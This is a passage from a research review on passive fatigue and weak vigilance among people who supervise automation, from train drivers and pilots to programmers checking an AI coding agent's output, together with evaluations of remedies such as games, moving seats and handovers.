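Thirteen signallers, who set routes for trains, worked in a simulator for about 15 minutes with automatic route setting and 15 minutes without it. In a separate study, 29 train drivers drove manually on a rural line with an older protection system, then drove on a high-speed line with the European Train Control System, which shows signals and speed limits on a display in the cab. On the high-speed line, 14 drivers controlled the speed themselves and 15 supervised automatic speed control.

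| Task | Average workload (100 = ideal) |
|---|---|
| Signaller, manual route setting | 103 |
| Signaller, automatic route setting | 82 |
| Driver, rural line, manual speed control | 96 |
| Driver, high-speed line, manual speed control | 75 |
| Driver, high-speed line, automatic speed control | 66 |

The signallers found their workload about right when they set routes by hand and somewhat too light when the computer did it. The drivers felt underloaded on the high-speed line even when they controlled the speed themselves. Automatic speed control lowered the average by another 9 points, which was not statistically significant. But the true difference would have had to be about 29 points for groups this small to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so the result does not show that automation had no effect.

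The larger drop came between the rural line and the high-speed line. In-cab signalling may have caused it, since drivers no longer had to look for signals beside the track. But the lines also differed in speed, and everyone rated the rural line first. Brandenburger's team did not measure performance, so it is unclear whether any of these workloads was low enough to be unsafe.

Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, studied 26 train drivers in manual and automated driving over two hours and found that fatigue built up significantly. Brandenburger's team later warned that drivers in such experiments are often curious about the new automation, which could hide part of its effect. If so, drivers who use it every day may become more tired than these experiments suggest.

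### Train drivers on a real track

In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and another six on a real railway in Saxony. The railway tests used trains that were not in regular service, on track closed to other traffic.

Each driver drove for 15 minutes, did a memory task for an hour and then drove for another 15 minutes. In the memory task, drivers listened to a series of numbers and had to enter either the current number or one from up to three steps earlier. During the drives, they sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange target beside the track. There were eight targets, or about one every two minutes.

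Average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on the nine-point Karolinska scale in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the real train. In both settings, heart rate variability increased and breathing slowed, as expected if arousal fell. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two drives in any of their tests. The EEG did not show the expected signs of fatigue, and drivers responded to the targets faster in the second drive, probably because they had practised.

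Bosch and colleagues wanted to learn how to detect passive fatigue, but they acknowledge that their hour of demanding memory work produces active fatigue. The drivers on the real track also controlled the speed themselves. The study therefore tests whether the sensors work in a moving cab, but provides no evidence about supervising automation on a real railway. The changes in breathing and heart rate are also hard to attribute to the memory task, because no group spent the hour resting and the drivers may just have relaxed as they got used to the experiment.

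The simulator drivers also had to keep operating a dead man's handle, a control that confirms the driver is awake. Bosch and colleagues cite older research in which drivers learned to operate such devices by habit and kept doing so correctly when their vigilance had declined. The number of actions a job requires is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep someone engaged.

### Pilots and drone operators

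Airline pilots have much less to do while cruising on autopilot than during take-off or landing. A 2023 experiment, cited by Bosch and colleagues, tested whether such a low workload causes passive fatigue. The researchers randomly assigned 26 well-rested, licensed pilots to an hour of either very low or moderate workload. The pilots used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that simulates some flying tasks, such as monitoring the aircraft's systems.

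The pilots with very little to do had significantly slower reactions than the others. This supports the hypothesis better than many of the car experiments, because the participants were trained professionals and lack of sleep is an unlikely explanation. But task engagement scores increased over the experiment and, contrary to expectation, increased more in the low-workload group.

The researchers suggest that monotony made the pilots poor judges of their own state, the same explanation Biondi's team offered for its drivers' reports. Alternatively, the pilots may have noticed they were drifting and tried to concentrate, which could raise engagement without fully restoring their reaction speed. Either way, the pilots reacted slowly without the loss of engagement that is supposed to be the main sign of passive fatigue.

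Hamann et al. (2026) describe two emerging plans for flying commercial aircraft with smaller crews. Slow reactions could become more dangerous with fewer people in the cockpit, because a second pilot can notice what the first has missed. However, two pilots on a quiet flight may both be underloaded.

A drone operator may supervise several aircraft at once, which adds work. But the drone supervisors in Wohleber's study lost engagement even though they had regular work. Most of it was the same two kinds of image task, so the variety of the work may matter as well as the amount.

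The drone and pilot results are hard to combine. Engagement fell among the fairly busy drone supervisors but rose among the underloaded pilots. The drone sessions were twice as long, and the drone participants were students, who may find a dull flying task less interesting than pilots do.

### Programmers who check an agent's code

A person who supervises an AI agent usually gives it a goal, waits while it works and then reviews the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. Two tasks had a visible failure, where the code failed an automatic check and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect, where the code was wrong but passed the check.

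In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the task's example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could find the defect by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should total zero.

People resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This does not prove that more time led to better checking, since fixing a defect also takes time.

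In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code beyond running the required automatic check. But in 23 cases their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Many of these people checked the wrong thing, whereas passive fatigue should mainly make people check less.

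Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that failure makes people more alert but that a single success may be enough to undo this.

This is less convincing because people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round of tasks resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects. If the extra care simply wore off, the success rate should have fallen from 50 percent back to about 39, not to 9. A success straight after a failure might make people unusually trusting, but the 9 percent figure comes from just six people. The silent defect was always their last task in each round, and one of their 12 results was missing. The researchers call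 the finding suggestive.

People resolved more of the silent defects as the session went on, from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three. In between, they had learned from their results that code could pass the check and still be wrong. Some became suspicious that the tasks contained traps. Any fatigue was too weak to cancel out this improvement.

The experiment was poorly suited to studying passive fatigue. The agent's code was wrong in four of six tasks, so participants were not supervising reliable automation. They also had regular work to do, and the researchers did not measure fatigue. Heart and breathing measures showed a gradual decline in arousal, but Dissanayake and colleagues attribute it to participants settling into the experiment.

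### Three reasons for weak review

People may review an agent's work badly because they have too little to do while it runs, because it produces too much to read, or because its past successes have made them trust it. Only having too little to do could cause passive fatigue. This fatigue should make people less engaged the longer they monitor the agent with little to do, even if they do not trust it and have little to read at the end.

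Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and several described growing trust. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Both adjusted how much they checked based on the AI's performance, as an alert but trusting person would.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are mainly concerned that agents give their supervisors too much output. An agent may produce plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than anyone can review them, and the supervisor may also have to approve action after action. Mitchell and colleagues use the common term "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to these requests. But the term does not show whether people approve carelessly because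 they are tired, because they trust the agent or because clicking has become a habit, as pressing a pedal can for a driver.

Evidence that people have too little to do is mostly anecdotal. One of Dissanayake's interviewees watched YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another linked reduced engagement to tiredness and slouching. A user who watches videos during the wait is closer to a Level 3 driver than a Level 2 driver, because the job does not require continuous monitoring. When the agent finishes, the user may suddenly have hundreds of lines of code to read, so the job could alternate between underload and overload within a few minutes.

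Workers' reports of tiredness also suggest more than one cause. Dissanayake and colleagues cite 2026 research by Fan and others on the load and fatigue of repeatedly verifying AI-written code. This sounds more like active fatigue, since verification is hard mental work. Mitchell and colleagues quote workers who find the supervision "stultifying" or describe it as babysitting, which sounds more like boredom or passive fatigue. These descriptions can't replace measurements of engagement and distress before and after a shift.

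An experiment could separate the three causes by giving all participants the same defects to find, but making some wait longer for each result, giving some much more code to read, and showing others a long run of correct results first. If long waits lowered both engagement and detection, and did so more as the session went on, that would be evidence of passive fatigue. Participants would have to watch the agent while they waited, because otherwise the experiment would mainly test the effects of doing something else.

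### Where researchers assume the effect

Much of the writing on AI oversight takes its account of attention from older research on automation. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) cite Bainbridge's claim that people can monitor effectively for only about half an hour. They raise the reasonable question of whether people who monitor AI systems will notice when to intervene, but they did not test it. They also cite research linking monitoring jobs to high stress and give air traffic control as an example, though a stressed controller is a better example of active fatigue than of passive fatigue.

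Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. They argue that if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the oversight will not be effective, because the person lacks the self-control it requires. The example is hypothetical, so it explains why passive fatigue would matter but is not evidence that it occurs.

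Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. They draw on studies of lost skills, excessive trust, overload and reduced vigilance, most of which are not about passive fatigue. They also describe a possible feedback loop that cars do not have in the same form. Developers often train AI models on people's feedback, so approving bad work could teach an agent to produce more of it. The loop remains a proposal, and it could occur even with a supervisor who is alert but too trusting.

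### Which features of a job matter

The table compares what people had to do in the main experiments with what happened to them.

| Job | What the person had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Train driver at grade 2 | watch continuously and act rarely | sleepier than remote operators |
| Remote train operator | do varied work and help trains on request | higher workload, less sleepiness |
| Pilot with very low workload | monitor simulated aircraft systems for an hour | slower reactions, but engagement rose |
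| Drone supervisor | attend to something about twice a minute | engagement fell over two hours |
| Programmer with an AI agent | review and correct each piece of code | missed most silent defects; fatigue not measured |

The best-supported risk factor for passive fatigue is monotonous, continuous watching with few real decisions. This conclusion depends heavily on simulator studies by one German research group, and those studies measured sleepiness more than engagement. The degree of automation does not predict passive fatigue well by itself, since people at the highest grade of train automation were less sleepy than those at the intermediate grade. The number of actions is also an unreliable predictor, because drivers can operate a dead man's handle by habit and the drone supervisors became disengaged despite regular work.

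The evidence is less clear on whether rare failures make the problem worse. The drone software and the coding agent both made frequent mistakes, so neither resembled a machine that works for days without an error. The train and pilot experiments compared types of work and levels of workload rather than failure rates. To isolate the effect of reliability, researchers would have to keep the monitoring task the same and vary only how often the machine fails, including rates so low that most people see no failure during a shift.

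Among people who supervise AI agents, those who watch a screen of running agents for hours in case something goes wrong would probably be most at risk. Each of Dissanayake's participants, by contrast, had new code to examine every few minutes.

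## What has been tried to keep supervisors alert

The simplest remedy for underload is to give supervisors more to do, but they may then stop watching the machine. Researchers have also tried rewards, physical stimulation, and changing how the person and the machine divide the work. *Beyond Detection* (2025), a three-page conference paper, is a systematic review of 34 studies of ways to prevent or reduce passive fatigue in drivers.

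Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues (2024), in *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving*, reviewed 12 studies. They could not pool the results because the experiments used different methods and measured fatigue in different ways. They also did not distinguish fatigue from drowsiness, so their review can't show whether anything works against passive fatigue in particular. Several experiments measured both how tired people felt or looked and how fast they responded, and the two kinds of measurement often led to different conclusions.

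### Games, quizzes and conversation

Some early experiments added a game to ordinary manual driving. *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver's Passive Task-Related Fatigue* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes one by Verwey and Zaidel, who gave drivers a voice-controlled box with games such as Tetris. Drivers with the box felt 14.6 percent less drowsy and made 44.4 percent fewer sleep-related errors, such as crossing a lane line. In 2009 Gershon and others reported that a trivia game could keep people's driving from deteriorating on a monotonous journey. But the drivers in these experiments were steering, so the results may not apply to supervisors, whose lapses are harder to notice.

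In *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014) tested trivia games and phone conversations during automated driving. Both activities limited the loss of engagement but did not speed up responses in a later emergency. According to Loew and colleagues, the activities also kept distress lower, and drivers controlled the car better while playing or talking. Neubauer and colleagues concluded that such activities may not make drivers more alert for long.

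Another experiment by Saxby's team, reported by Loew and colleagues, tested phone conversation after people were already fatigued. First, 160 people spent 30 minutes either driving or riding in a fully automated car. Everyone then drove manually for about five minutes, and some talked on the phone about a near miss they had once had. Those who talked kept their lane better but were no more engaged than the others. People who had come from the automated car still braked late. In a 2019 review, Matthews and colleagues concluded that phone activities had complex effects that depended on how researchers set up the task.

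*It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2017) compared an interesting activity with a dull one. Fifty-six BMW employees each took two rides of about half an hour in a simulated Level 3 car. During one ride they answered quiz questions on a tablet. During the other, the tablet showed a new letter every 10 to 15 seconds, and they had to touch the screen whenever it was a "p". After 25 minutes they had to take over the driving because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

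Sleepiness and eye closure increased during the letter task but not during the quiz. Takeover times did not differ significantly. In the accident, however, people took an average of 3.14 seconds to brake or steer after the quiz and 2.65 seconds after the letter task. Assuming that 28 people did each task before the accident, the standard error of this difference is

√(1.60²/28 + 1.68²/28) ≈ 0.44 seconds

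The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from responses about 0.4 seconds faster after the quiz to responses 1.4 seconds slower. The quiz kept people awake, but it could still have delayed their response by a second or more. Both tasks also kept people's eyes on the tablet, so the experiment did not test whether a quiz helps someone who has to watch the road.

Loew and colleagues describe several similar experiments. The table compares people who had an activity with people who had none or who only supervised the car. The last row instead uses a period of relaxing music as the comparison.

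| Activity | Participants | Fatigue | Taking over or reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or watching a video | 48 | lower | no clear difference |
| Activities of their own choice | 42 | no clear difference in blinking | mostly no clear difference |
| Tetris | 40 | lower | no clear difference |
| Talking to a voice assistant | 24 | lower; none nodded off, compared with six without it | no clear difference in average takeover time |
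| Dictation or exercise, in a real car | 71 | none rated above 7 out of 9 | no clear effect of fatigue |

Activities therefore often reduce fatigue without making people faster, possibly because the distraction slows them down as much as being more awake speeds them up. People who talked to the assistant did rate their mental workload higher.

The tests may also hide a benefit of these activities, because a takeover request tells drivers that they are needed, and an alarm can rouse even a drowsy person. Most of these experiments did not test a supervisor's main job, which is to notice a failure when there is no alarm, so their results are most relevant to Level 3. In a Level 2 car, a driver who reads a tablet to stay alert has already stopped supervising.

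It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Loew and colleagues cite evidence that the usual remedies in manual driving, such as music or an open window, help for only 10 to 20 minutes. In the studies they reviewed, the activities and other measures lasted between 4.5 minutes and an hour. They recommend starting an activity once the driver is tired, because it may be less annoying then, and continuing it as long as possible. Researchers waited for signs of drowsiness in only one of the 12 studies, which had 16 participants.

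Conversation may work better when the driver does not have to look at anything. Large, Burnett and colleagues, in *Stimulating Conversation*, had 20 people take two 30-minute simulator drives on a dull road, one with a digital assistant that talked to them. With the assistant, drivers felt more alert, had larger pupils, looked around the road more widely and responded earlier to a possible hazard. Few other studies have found that people both felt better and responded faster. But these drivers were driving manually, so they already had a reason to look at the road.

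### Rewards, sounds and moving seats

Another approach is to make the main task more rewarding. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment by Massar and others in which people performed better on a vigilance task, and stayed engaged for longer, when they were rewarded for doing well. Their pupils were also larger before each signal, a sign of higher arousal. This fits Chong and Baldwin's account, in which attention depends on a task's benefits and drawbacks.

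Bier and others tested whether talking to a passenger or playing a game would keep drivers alert in a simulator. Thirty-one people took three manual motorway drives of more than two hours each, on separate days. On one they drove alone, on another they talked to a passenger, and on the third they played a driving game about every 15 minutes. Players earned points for keeping precisely to the lane, the speed limit or a safe distance, then answered questions such as how far away the car in front was. The best player won a 50-euro voucher.

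| Measure | Alone | Driving game | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sleepiness (9-point scale) | +2.23 | +1.35 | −0.35 |
| Crashes into the barrier or ditch | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Out-of-place road signs recognised (of 3) | 2.42 | 2.84 | 2.03 |
| Reaction to a wild boar on the road | 1.95 s | 2.04 s | 1.82 s |

People felt most awake with the passenger but recognised the fewest signs. With the game, they felt sleepier than with the passenger but recognised more signs, probably because the game directed their attention to the road. Reaction times did not differ significantly. A similar game that gives points for spotting hazards or predicting what the automation will do next might suit a supervisor, but this experiment did not include automation. It also did not separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of having something to do.

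Spoken messages can make information easier to take in, but it is less clear whether they keep people alert between messages. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024), 39 people steered a simulated car that controlled its own speed (Level 1 automation). They had to respond to one critical message on electronic road signs and ignore four others. For half of the session, a voice also read the messages aloud.

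With the voice, people responded an average of 158 metres before the sign instead of 67. At the speed limit of 110 km/h (30.6 metres a second), this gave them

(158 − 67) / 30.6 ≈ 3 seconds

more to act. Much of this gain came from the design, because the voice started 250 metres away and finished before the text was fully legible.

To see whether the voice also raised alertness in general, the researchers measured how fast people reacted to the brake lights of the car in front. People reacted equally fast in the halves with and without the voice. The group that heard the voice in the first half reacted faster throughout (1.8 seconds, versus 2.15 in the other group), and Pi-Ruano and colleagues suggest that its alerting effect carried over into the second half. But the two groups already differed in their tendency to mind-wander, which could also explain the difference. In the group that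 heard the voice in the second half, alpha power was higher in that half than in the first, so the voice did not prevent the usual rise over time.

Physical stimulation does not need the driver's attention, which is its main advantage over a game. Lee and colleagues fitted a car with a seat that slightly adjusted its backrest, cushion and lumbar support every minute. Twenty people drove a quiet Korean motorway for 90 minutes on each of two days, once with the seat still and once with it moving during the second half of the drive. Overall fatigue rose by 0.88 standard deviations over the drive with the moving seat, compared with 1.83 over the drive with the still seat. Drivers also showed fewer signs of drowsiness, such as yawning, with the moving seat.

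Eye closure rose from 0.49 to 0.76 percent of the time with the still seat but stayed about the same with the moving one. The rise was statistically significant but small, about half a second more in every three minutes. Drivers also knew when the seat was moving, so their expectations may have affected their ratings. The researchers had switched off the car's driver assistance to see whether driving got worse, so the trial does not show that the seat helps supervisors. It also did not measure reactions to a hazard. In the team's earlier simulator study, drivers became 93 milliseconds slower to brake over the drive with an ordinary seat but not with the moving one.

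Cool air also seems to help a little. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Schmidt and others in which blowing air at 15°C onto drivers' faces lowered sleepiness by 0.5 to 0.6 points on the nine-point scale.

### Handing control back at intervals

A car could return control to the driver before fatigue develops. The closest test of this is a simulator experiment by Bourrelly and others, which Loew and colleagues describe. Thirty people watched a film while the car drove itself for 10 minutes, then for an hour, then for another 10 minutes, and they took over at the end of each phase.

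After the hour-long phase, people were more tired than after either short phase. They also took longer to put their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, and they swerved more sharply. Practice can't explain the delay, since it should have made the second takeover faster than the first. Fatigue also didn't just build up over the session, since people were no more tired after the last phase than after the first. Driving for a short while may have refreshed them. But they may also have been more absorbed in the film after an hour, and none of them was supervising the car.

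More frequent handovers have a drawback, because people may need time to readjust after each one. The supervisors in Saxby's experiments still braked late about two minutes after taking over. Suppose a driver needs two minutes to readjust and drives manually only for that long. With a handover after every 10 minutes of automation, the driver spends 2 minutes in every 12, or 17 percent of the journey, driving below their best, compared with 3 percent with a handover after every hour. Frequent handovers would be worthwhile only if shorter spells of automation made people readjust much faster, or if the car chose quiet stretches of road for the handovers.

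Letting drivers choose when to use automation did not protect them from fatigue, so the car or the employer would probably have to set the schedule. Matthews and colleagues list regulating the level of automation and choosing staff who resist fatigue well among the possible remedies for passive fatigue. They urge careful evaluation before anyone uses these measures.

### Attention warnings and test failures

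Some systems try directly to get supervisors to check more, whatever caused their checking to decline. Many Level 2 cars require a hand on the wheel, and some use a camera to track where the driver is looking. If the driver seems inattentive, the car may give a warning or stop offering automation. An earlier review of driver monitoring research from 2017 to 2022, also called *Beyond Detection*, found plenty of work on detecting impaired drivers but much less on what the car should do next.

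Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested the hand-on-wheel rule in a larger simulator experiment. They divided 91 students into seven groups, all doing a memory task on a laptop while driving or supervising. Two groups supervised a Level 2 car, one with a hand on the wheel and the other with hands off. After about a minute the car headed for a fallen tree without warning, and a minute later for a stalled motorcycle.

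Ten of the 13 people with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 with a hand on it. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 experiments. Yet the two groups spent about the same share of the time looking away from the road (76 and 74 percent). Holding the wheel may have reminded people that they could steer, or made steering easier, but it did not make them watch the road more. A car that checks only for a hand on the wheel could miss most of a driver's inattention. Drivers might also come to hold the wheel out of habit, as train drivers do with a dead man's handle.

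Test failures are another way to keep people checking. The system would occasionally show a harmless fake fault, such as a wrong reading on a display, and record whether the supervisor reported it. Supervisors would see faults more often and learn when they had missed one. None of the 12 studies in Loew's review used test failures, so their effect on passive fatigue is unknown.

Cabrall's experiment hints that encountering one hazard might make supervisors more likely to respond to the next. Most of the hands-off group did nothing about the tree, but only 2 of the 13 did nothing about the motorcycle that came later. Cabrall and colleagues expect less of this learning on real roads, where hazards are much further apart.

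In the earlier model of checking, the best interval between checks is proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the failure rate. If test failures make faults 100 times as frequent, the best interval becomes 10 times shorter, but only if missing a test is as bad for the supervisor as missing a real failure. Supervisors who know that most faults are harmless tests have little reason to check more often unless they face some consequence for missing a test. They might even dismiss a real failure as a test.

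### Letting the person drive

Four of the remaining groups in Cabrall's experiment reversed the usual roles. The person drove, and the automation took over only when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road for too long. It then steered the car to the middle of the lane and gradually slowed down until the driver looked back at the road. In two of these groups, the automation took over only if the car was also about to leave its lane or hit something, which reduced its share of the driving from 56 to 17 percent. The seventh group drove without any automation.

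Drivers with the backup looked away 54 percent of the time, almost the same as people driving without automation (53 percent) and much less than supervisors (75 percent). They failed to notice or try to avoid 3 percent of the obstacles, while supervisors did nothing about 31 percent. However, the researchers measured the obstacle responses differently, using steering and braking records for the supervisors and the experimenter's observations for the drivers with the backup.

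Drivers with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while drivers without automation avoided it in all 24 of theirs. In 19 of the 45 crashes, drivers were trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. A malfunction of the experimental system caused another 18. Drivers therefore stayed attentive, but this version of the backup was dangerous.

A backup system should prevent passive fatigue, since the driver always has something to do. But the experiment could not test this because the drives lasted less than three minutes. The design would not solve every problem of dull roads either, because Saxby's normal drivers also lost engagement over 50 minutes. It also removes the break from driving that many people want from automation. If the backup became very reliable, drivers might look away more because they expected it to save them. Cabrall and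 colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the backup from some drivers, but those who could see when it was active were no more distracted.

### What the results mean for the theories

Depletion theory predicts that extra work should tire a supervisor further. In the experiments with quizzes, Tetris and conversation, extra work made supervisors less sleepy, so depletion is a poor explanation for their tiredness. It could still explain missed signals, because few of these experiments tested whether busy supervisors detect more. If busy supervisors do detect more, withdrawn effort or shrinking capacity would be a better explanation. The texting experiment by Matthews's team is the best evidence that they may: people who texted during automation later responded faster in an emergency.

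Timing is again a problem for the theory of shrinking capacity. In Bourrelly's experiment, people took over more slowly after an hour than after 10 minutes. In Saxby's phone experiment, those who had been in the automated car still braked late, although some of them had been talking while driving. The phone result is consistent with the theory if the conversation used up the capacity it restored.

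The effect of rewards in Massar's experiment suggests that people had withdrawn effort rather than run out of resources, since rewards should not keep improving performance once resources are gone. Low arousal best explains why the moving seat and cool air helped drivers, because neither gave them extra work, a reward or a reminder of what to watch for. However, both may have relieved ordinary sleepiness, and neither study shows that the same stimulation would help a supervisor notice a failure.
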